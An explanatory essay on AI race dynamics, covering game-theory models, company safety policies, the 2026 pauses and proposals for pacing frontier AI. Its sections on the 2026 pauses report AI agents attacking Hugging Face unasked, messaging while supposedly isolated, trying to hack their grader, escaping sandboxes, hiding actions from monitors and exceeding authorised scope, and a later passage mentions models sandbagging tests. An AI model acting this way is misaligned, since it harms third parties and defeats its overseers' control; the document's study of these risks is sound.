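*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

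A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary randomly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. When µ is 4, it can make up only a quarter of that gap, so skill matters more than recklessness.

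Each team picks the safety level, s, that serves it best given what the others choose. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

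| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.*

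Less enmity always reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, but it has to take enough risk to make competing pointless for the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead runs none.

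That is worrying for AI, because the leading companies publish their models' test scores and are rarely far apart. But it isn't an argument against inspecting companies' safety measures, because the harmful knowledge in Armstrong and colleagues' model is about capability, not precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. They would rather see teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

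The model leaves out a good deal. Teams choose only once, and nobody can reward them for being careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model in terms of firms, points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A real firm might expect other people to suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack carried out with its AI system, for example, which would give it less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

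Enmity also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. In the model, e equals a team's loss from being beaten divided by its loss from a disaster. A company that comes to see a disaster as twice as bad therefore has half the enmity, even if it dislikes its rival as much as before.

### When holding back pays

An example with two companies and invented numbers illustrates this. Each company either races or paces itself, deliberately limiting how fast its most capable AI advances. A company that races alone takes 5 units of business from the other, and if both race, their gains cancel out. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if neither races, 8% if one does and 12% if both do. Each company loses D if a catastrophe happens.

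| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Both pace | Race while the other paces | Pace while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1 | +1 | −9 | −6 |
| 100 | −2 | −3 | −13 | −12 |
| 150 | −3 | −7 | −17 | −18 |

*An illustration. Each figure is one company's expected result, combining business won or lost with the expected cost of a catastrophe.*

At D = 50, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race, and each ends up with −6 when it could have had −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Samuel Hammond thinks the leading companies are in one. Promises wouldn't help, because each company would gain by breaking its own. A penalty of more than 3 units for racing would solve the problem, but somebody outside the two companies would have to impose it.

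When the feared loss D is 100, racing alone is worse for a company than pacing together, but pacing alone is worst of all. Each company should pace if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A good reason to believe the other will pace is therefore enough, without the threat of a penalty. The trust they need falls as the feared loss grows. Each company has to be about 94% sure of the other at D = 85, but only about 8% sure at D = 120.

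At D = 150, pacing pays even if the other company races.

A company is always better off racing when D is below about 83, and always better off pacing when D is above 125. Both thresholds rise in proportion to the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 10 units instead of 5, the thresholds would be 167 and 250, and a company that put D at 150 would always race. Recursive self-improvement could raise the reward in this way, because a company whose AI helps to build the next model might turn a small lead into a large one.

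*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that a large enough catastrophe would restrain anyone. In its model, the winner gains a big advantage, everybody shares the catastrophe, and rivals race however large the damage, D, is. The two-company example comes close to this result if one company racing is as dangerous as two, so that the risk is 12% either way. A company whose rival is racing then can't reduce the danger by holding back, and it does 5 units better by racing too, whatever D is. Mutual restraint would still be possible above D = 50, but only if the companies trusted each other.

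One company's restraint probably does a lot to protect against accidents with its own systems, but it achieves much less if the danger comes from a capability that a rival will reach a few months later anyway.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racers misjudge their own interests. They may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and by racing they make opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some companies that believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma are in the middle range, where trust would be enough.

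### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

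Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-company example, this corresponds to a company's fear of pacing alone, which is the worst outcome at both D = 50 and D = 100. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, but that it was preparing for the possibility.

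The original promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an escape clause in the earlier versions. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals are careful, rather than starting from strong ones that it could relax if rivals were careless.

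Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, think the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

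In Version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay if it has a significant lead in developing AI that could automate the work of top research teams, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing case for safety. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort, though not necessarily to delay, to match any rival's better safeguard that costs no more to adopt. It kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in the July 2026 version.

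Neither promise to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic resembles a company in the middle range that will pace itself if it can trust the others, but it wants strong evidence about all of them. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Other companies made their restraint conditional too. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

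Each of these clauses is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they mean that one careless release could give several companies a reason to relax their safeguards. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks since Anthropic published its own, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that the agents tried to hack the program that was grading them. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could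 take over the entire internet. He urges every company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

For a while, the AI companies showed some restraint. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He cautioned that the companies had no formal agreement to do so.

| Company | When | How long | What it held back |
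|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | about four months | release of its Mythos model |
| OpenAI | announced on 18 August | two weeks | reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to prepare its latest models for release |
| OpenAI | until 28 August | not stated | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run |
| Anthropic | announced on 31 August | several weeks | riskier training environments |
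| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | training and internal use of its most capable models |
| Anthropic | November to January | at least six weeks | initial training of its next model |

*The main unilateral pauses and delays of 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in "Path to Astra" (September 2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026).*

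OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. They succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems, communicate when they should have been isolated, and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training. It says the agents found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

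OpenAI found and fixed serious weaknesses in eleven days, which suggests that it could have done this work before the escape. Outsiders still can't be sure how much safer its systems are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

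Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, so it held back its riskier model without leaving the market to its rivals.

### What the pauses cost

The companies mostly lost time by pausing. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) links that delay to the company's continuing safety work. The delay may have hurt OpenAI more than the lost training time, since a listing would have raised money for computing power.

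Anthropic made a larger concession by moving the start of initial training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling this "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

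Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had listed them on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a reason for the rise unrelated to the delay. A major share index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the stock. But the price would probably not have risen so much if investors had thought the delay would make Anthropic lose its competitive position.

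The same blogger questions whether anyone can check the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original start date and will decide when it has done enough. The one outside check is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because false statements to investors carry legal risk, the blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something.

Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing. Apart from Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, the companies mainly delayed work that was not yet earning money. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. That is the strongest evidence that a company will sometimes give up a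 real advantage, although only Anthropic can say how large its lead was.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting rule in November. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides for itself what qualifies. The distinction will often be unclear, because better methods for finding a model's errors can also make the model more useful.

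### Why short pauses did not become a general slowdown

The pauses show that competition does not rule out restraint. In the two-company example, neither company would ever hold back at D = 50, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused. But a short pause after a security failure may simply be good business, because another escape could bring lawsuits or a government ban. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

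*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Their endorsement doesn't reveal how large a loss (D) they fear. Companies that put D at 50 would ask for limits to bind their rivals, and companies that put it at 100 would ask because they want to be able to trust their rivals. Only companies that put D above 125 would slow down without asking anyone for limits.

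Others dissented, including Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to AI developers, so it would lose sales if they trained fewer models, even if the slowdown left the developers' competitive positions unchanged.

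A single dissenter matters more when there are many competitors. If a company will slow down only when all four of its main rivals do, and each is 90% likely to, the chance that all four will is only 66%. If one of them is only 30% likely to slow down, that chance falls to 22%. A company can therefore have little reason to expect everyone to slow down, even when most of the industry endorses doing so.

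*AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026, reposted from Axios) found no new laws and no real enforcement by the end of November, eleven weeks after the labs' joint endorsement. It also describes employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, including some who want to stop training new ones. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company makes six weeks of last year's progress in three weeks, so a six-week delay slows it less than the acceleration has sped it up.

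### Whether a careful leader improves the race

Anthropic responds to competition differently, with what it calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using the market to make rivals adopt them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

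His evidence for the recruiting effect is his own experience, but other evidence suggests that rivals imitate Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Some companies also copied its filters against questions about biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required such frameworks. In September, Sam Altman agreed within hours to match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

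Anthropic (2026) has also described where the approach fell short. It had hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also came to think that the strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable spy agencies, might be impossible without collective action. The research organisation RAND considers that level of security not currently possible.

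So rivals have copied measures that required little sacrifice. There is much less evidence that they will copy measures that require large sacrifices, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause suggests that the company does not expect them to.

Zvi Mowshowitz replies on his blog that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as to the "top" on safety, and so encourages others to run both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain if the safety standards at the "top" are far too low. He also worries that recruiting could make a practice seem more important than it is, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. He reports that the promise about outside evaluators has weakened in practice because companies are reluctant to expose their trade secrets.

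Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of what the race to the top has to achieve. Two bitter enemies with µ at 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability face a 50% chance of disaster. If a third company joins them, the chance rises to 67%. But the newcomer might also reduce how much precautions slow every team down, for instance by publishing its methods or by making precautions attractive to staff and customers. If it halves the slowdown, the chance of disaster falls to 33%. If it reduces the slowdown by a third, the chance is 50%, the same as without the newcomer. This calculation favors Anthropic in one respect, because the model ignores timing, and a third competitor may also bring the dangerous systems sooner.

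Amodei admits that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices more strongly, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to settle for second or joint first place. Its influence would probably shrink, but its rivals would also feel less pressure to hurry. Amodei's other reason for staying at the frontier is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic doesn't have to lead its American rivals for that, as long as some of them stay ahead of those states.

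## Limiting the pace of the most capable AI

A company that would slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same needs a limit that covers them all. Its designers must decide what the limit prohibits, what event triggers it and who checks that companies comply. Researchers, employees and company heads have proposed limits on training, capability, release and the use of AI to do AI research. Companies could get around each of these to some extent.

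### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one AI developer discovers a dangerous capability, all developers should stop related work. Developers would test each frontier model for abilities such as helping to design a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause, and the others, once told, would pause work on similar models. The developer would contain the model, find out why it failed and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the safeguards met a set standard.

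The pause covers training the failed model and others like it, releasing them, giving customers access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. Nobody can withdraw access to an open-weight model, so the participants would have to keep their frontier models closed.

Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test and how similar two models must be for both to be paused. A company that wanted to continue could argue that its model had a different design or different training data, or it could test less thoroughly to avoid finding anything. To make this harder, Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders read documents and interview staff. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that AI companies should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this doesn't settle the hard question of how dangerous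 is sufficient.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to stop whenever any model failed the auditor's tests. Finally, a law could require the tests and the pauses.

The versions carry different legal risks. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. A pact to delay new models could look like a cartel, even if its members' motives were good. A company that pauses alone or to obey a law has made no such agreement. The agreement and the shared auditor are riskier. Alaga and Schuett think a third party that passes on the warnings could avoid some of the antitrust problems, though a court might still treat promises made through an auditor as an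 agreement among the companies.

The versions with the least antitrust risk are the weakest one and the one that requires legislation. The pauses of summer 2026 resembled the weakest version, since each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*).

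The letter called for the means to slow down without saying when to use them, so people with different plans could sign, including Dean Ball, who wants only a temporary slowdown. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which published its own proposals a week after the letter, disagree about pacing. Some think aggressive pacing would clearly be good today, while others think it would make little difference or help only slightly.

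Dario Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his September essay. He has a personal reason to dislike delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can now study dangerous behavior in them. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

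Amodei gives no figure for "greatly", but a fairly small reduction in risk would be enough to justify a delay. By Bostrom's reasoning, at actual death rates, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points, far less than Scott Alexander thinks a good, unhurried safety team could achieve. It is much more doubtful whether companies would use the time well, which Amodei concedes they must do.

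His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledges that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, which again raises the antitrust problem.

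Embedded evaluators come first because no company has reason to trust a limit it can't check. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators who work inside an AI company can check whether it trained a model as it claims, which they couldn't tell from the finished model alone. Amodei describes this as checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

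Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which was awkward for a company that had just called for a slowdown. This suggests that evaluators can embarrass a company even when they depend on it for access. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons, so outsiders have to trust METR's estimate.

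Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research itself is unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That would give software maintainers more time before criminals get a new model. It would not reduce dangers inside the company, which would still use the models to help build their successors. A ban on release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test.

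### Amodei's proposed law

By the end of November, Amodei wanted legislation, and his second essay sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company starts to train, use internally or release a new frontier model | The company assesses the model's alignment, monitoring and security, and reports serious incidents |
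| Testing and auditing | A company has a frontier model to test | A government agency or licensed tester checks for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security, and regulators can block an unacceptable model |
| Embedded evaluators | All the time | Outsiders get employee-like access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A new model is much more capable than earlier ones | For 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides so, the company can't use it to improve later frontier models |
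| Pacing | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safety | Regulators block its training or deployment |

*Amodei's five principles of November 2026.*

The essay gives no values for the capability thresholds. Amodei would leave them to a qualified agency, so the law's strictness would depend mostly on decisions nobody has made yet.

He also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied with the law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. Buterin prefers liability, but Amodei wants regulation as well because he thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

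Anthropic has started to follow the principles voluntarily, though Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has postponed its next training run and moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It also put off the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such a large number suggests that the delay was useful.

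### A waiting period for automated research

The waiting period is the most original of the five principles. Amodei distinguishes today's use of AI as a research assistant from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks full recursive self-improvement is not possible yet but may be soon, and that no company should attempt it. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The waiting period would stop the cycle from speeding up without limit and give people time to study each model before it helps build another.

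The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which the only models companies could use for AI research are those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The effect of either rule depends on how quickly a company can build a new model with help from the previous one. If that takes t days and the wait is W days, the company can complete at most 365/(t + W) generations a year.

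| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 month | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

*Generations of models per year, assuming that each needs the help of the one before and that no work on the next begins until the wait is over.*

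At a pace of one model every six months, Anthropic's 14-day rule has little effect. If models could build their successors in a day, as Samuel Hammond expects from full automation, a 60-day wait would cut 365 generations a year to six. The AI Futures Project sees this difference as an advantage of its own version, because people who doubt that self-improvement will run away can accept a rule that would barely slow development if they are right.

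The table also supports the complaint that Amodei's limit is too loose. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. With a 60-day wait, a company could still go from two generations a year to six, and each might be a bigger step than today's. The nine-month rule would keep it below two. Amodei would presumably answer that an agency could extend the wait, but that would work only if the agency noticed the need in time.

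Companies could also avoid triggering the rule. If the rule applies only to a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, a company could improve its models in several steps too small to qualify. It could also keep working with older models during the wait, or describe its research as safety work, which is exempt. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise when a model is doing AI research, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. But a ban without exemptions would also keep the newest models out of safety research, where Amodei most wants to use them.

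### A ceiling on capability

OpenAI would rather limit capability directly. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling and stay below it until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Developers now rely heavily on programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A successor to these monitors is one milestone that would allow progress past the ceiling.

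He would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and that model, so a small drop in perplexity can accompany a very large gain in capability.

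Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they would be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling, for which he gives no number.

A perplexity ceiling would be easy to get around. Companies use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare, and nobody outside OpenAI can check scores that come from its private code. A model can also become more capable without any change in perplexity, for example when its developer teaches it to reason step by step. A company at the ceiling could stop improving prediction, move its researchers to later stages of training, and keep making its models more capable. Pachocki acknowledges these weaknesses and would use other measures too.

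The AI Futures Project suggests a broad index of tests, including private ones that companies can't practise for. A company might still train its model to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, or by having AIs search the company's research records.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders turned the idea into a general policy. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They think even perfectly aligned AI might be impossible for people to control if it were far beyond human understanding. They complain that they have to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow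 comparable standards, and mention that their September pause hurt them competitively.

OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies would agree on among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Antitrust lawyers also worry about agreements between rivals not to build better products. Amodei's proposed law would avoid both problems by giving the decision to a regulator, but Congress would have to pass it.

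Capability is difficult to measure, but the usual alternative, measuring training compute, has drawbacks too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that compute thresholds quickly go out of date, the same fault that Buterin found in California's SB-1047. They add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, which training compute doesn't measure. They propose regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. A company would then stay under supervision however it made its next advance, though the regulator would still have to decide what to forbid.

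### Rationing compute and risk

The AI Futures Project would start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, because this is the easiest limit to check. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The project sees this as a stopgap that could begin with almost no preparation.

Companies could then resume some research under a compute quota. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would verify these percentages. Unlike a pause, the quota would let companies keep earning money from their existing models.

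The safety share creates the same difficulty as Amodei's exemption, because much research serves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project's clever answer is to make companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. But a company might leave its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less useful. The group would therefore start with a share of 5%, allow some redactions and adjust the rules before raising the share.

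A company could evade the customer share by selling compute to a friendly firm that would use it to generate training data and send the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Researchers could also offset the limit on compute by finding more efficient methods. The group assumes that safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, on top of the 5% spent on capabilities directly. If a company would otherwise have spent half its compute on capabilities, the drop to 10% would be a fivefold cut. Methods that doubled each processor's effective output every year would offset this cut in about 2.3 years.

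If the limit ends suddenly, it could lead to the sort of rush it was meant to prevent. Suppose a company's total compute doubles while it is under the quota. When the quota ends, the company can immediately raise its capability research from 5% to 50% of its compute. That is a tenfold jump, and it gives this research twice as much compute as before the limit. A regulator could instead raise the share in small steps, provided that the limit ended as planned and not because a new government abolished it. The AI Futures Project worries more about a sudden end to long international agreements, where far more unused compute could build up.

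A quota also slows progress too early. According to the group's modelling, most of the time gained comes while AI is still relatively weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. For now, they recommend trial runs with a safety share of 5 to 20%.

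The group prefers to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the months ahead, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. A company could then move faster if it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

The 1% figure comes from an example with three frontier companies. The group assumes a 75% chance of disaster over 18 months at full speed, a figure Gan also uses. That is about 2.5% a month for each company. At 1% a month each, the three companies' total risk over 18 months would be about 42%. If caution stretched the period to 30 months and each company used its full allowance, the total would be 60%, so the limit would have to tighten as development slowed. The group compares its figure with American aviation rules,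 which allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the accident could kill everyone. The group proposes such a high limit because it doubts that the United States could do better alone without falling behind China.

Nobody knows how to estimate such probabilities reliably, and companies would press the assessors for low numbers. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who themselves work at the AI Futures Project, wrote in November that regulating models case by case would fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover and Sheffield were criticizing Amodei's plan, but their argument applies at least as much to a limit of 1% a month.

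### What is already in force

The closest thing to a common American standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee.

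The accord overlaps with Amodei's proposals on monitoring and outside evaluation, but contains no waiting period or capability threshold. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient one.

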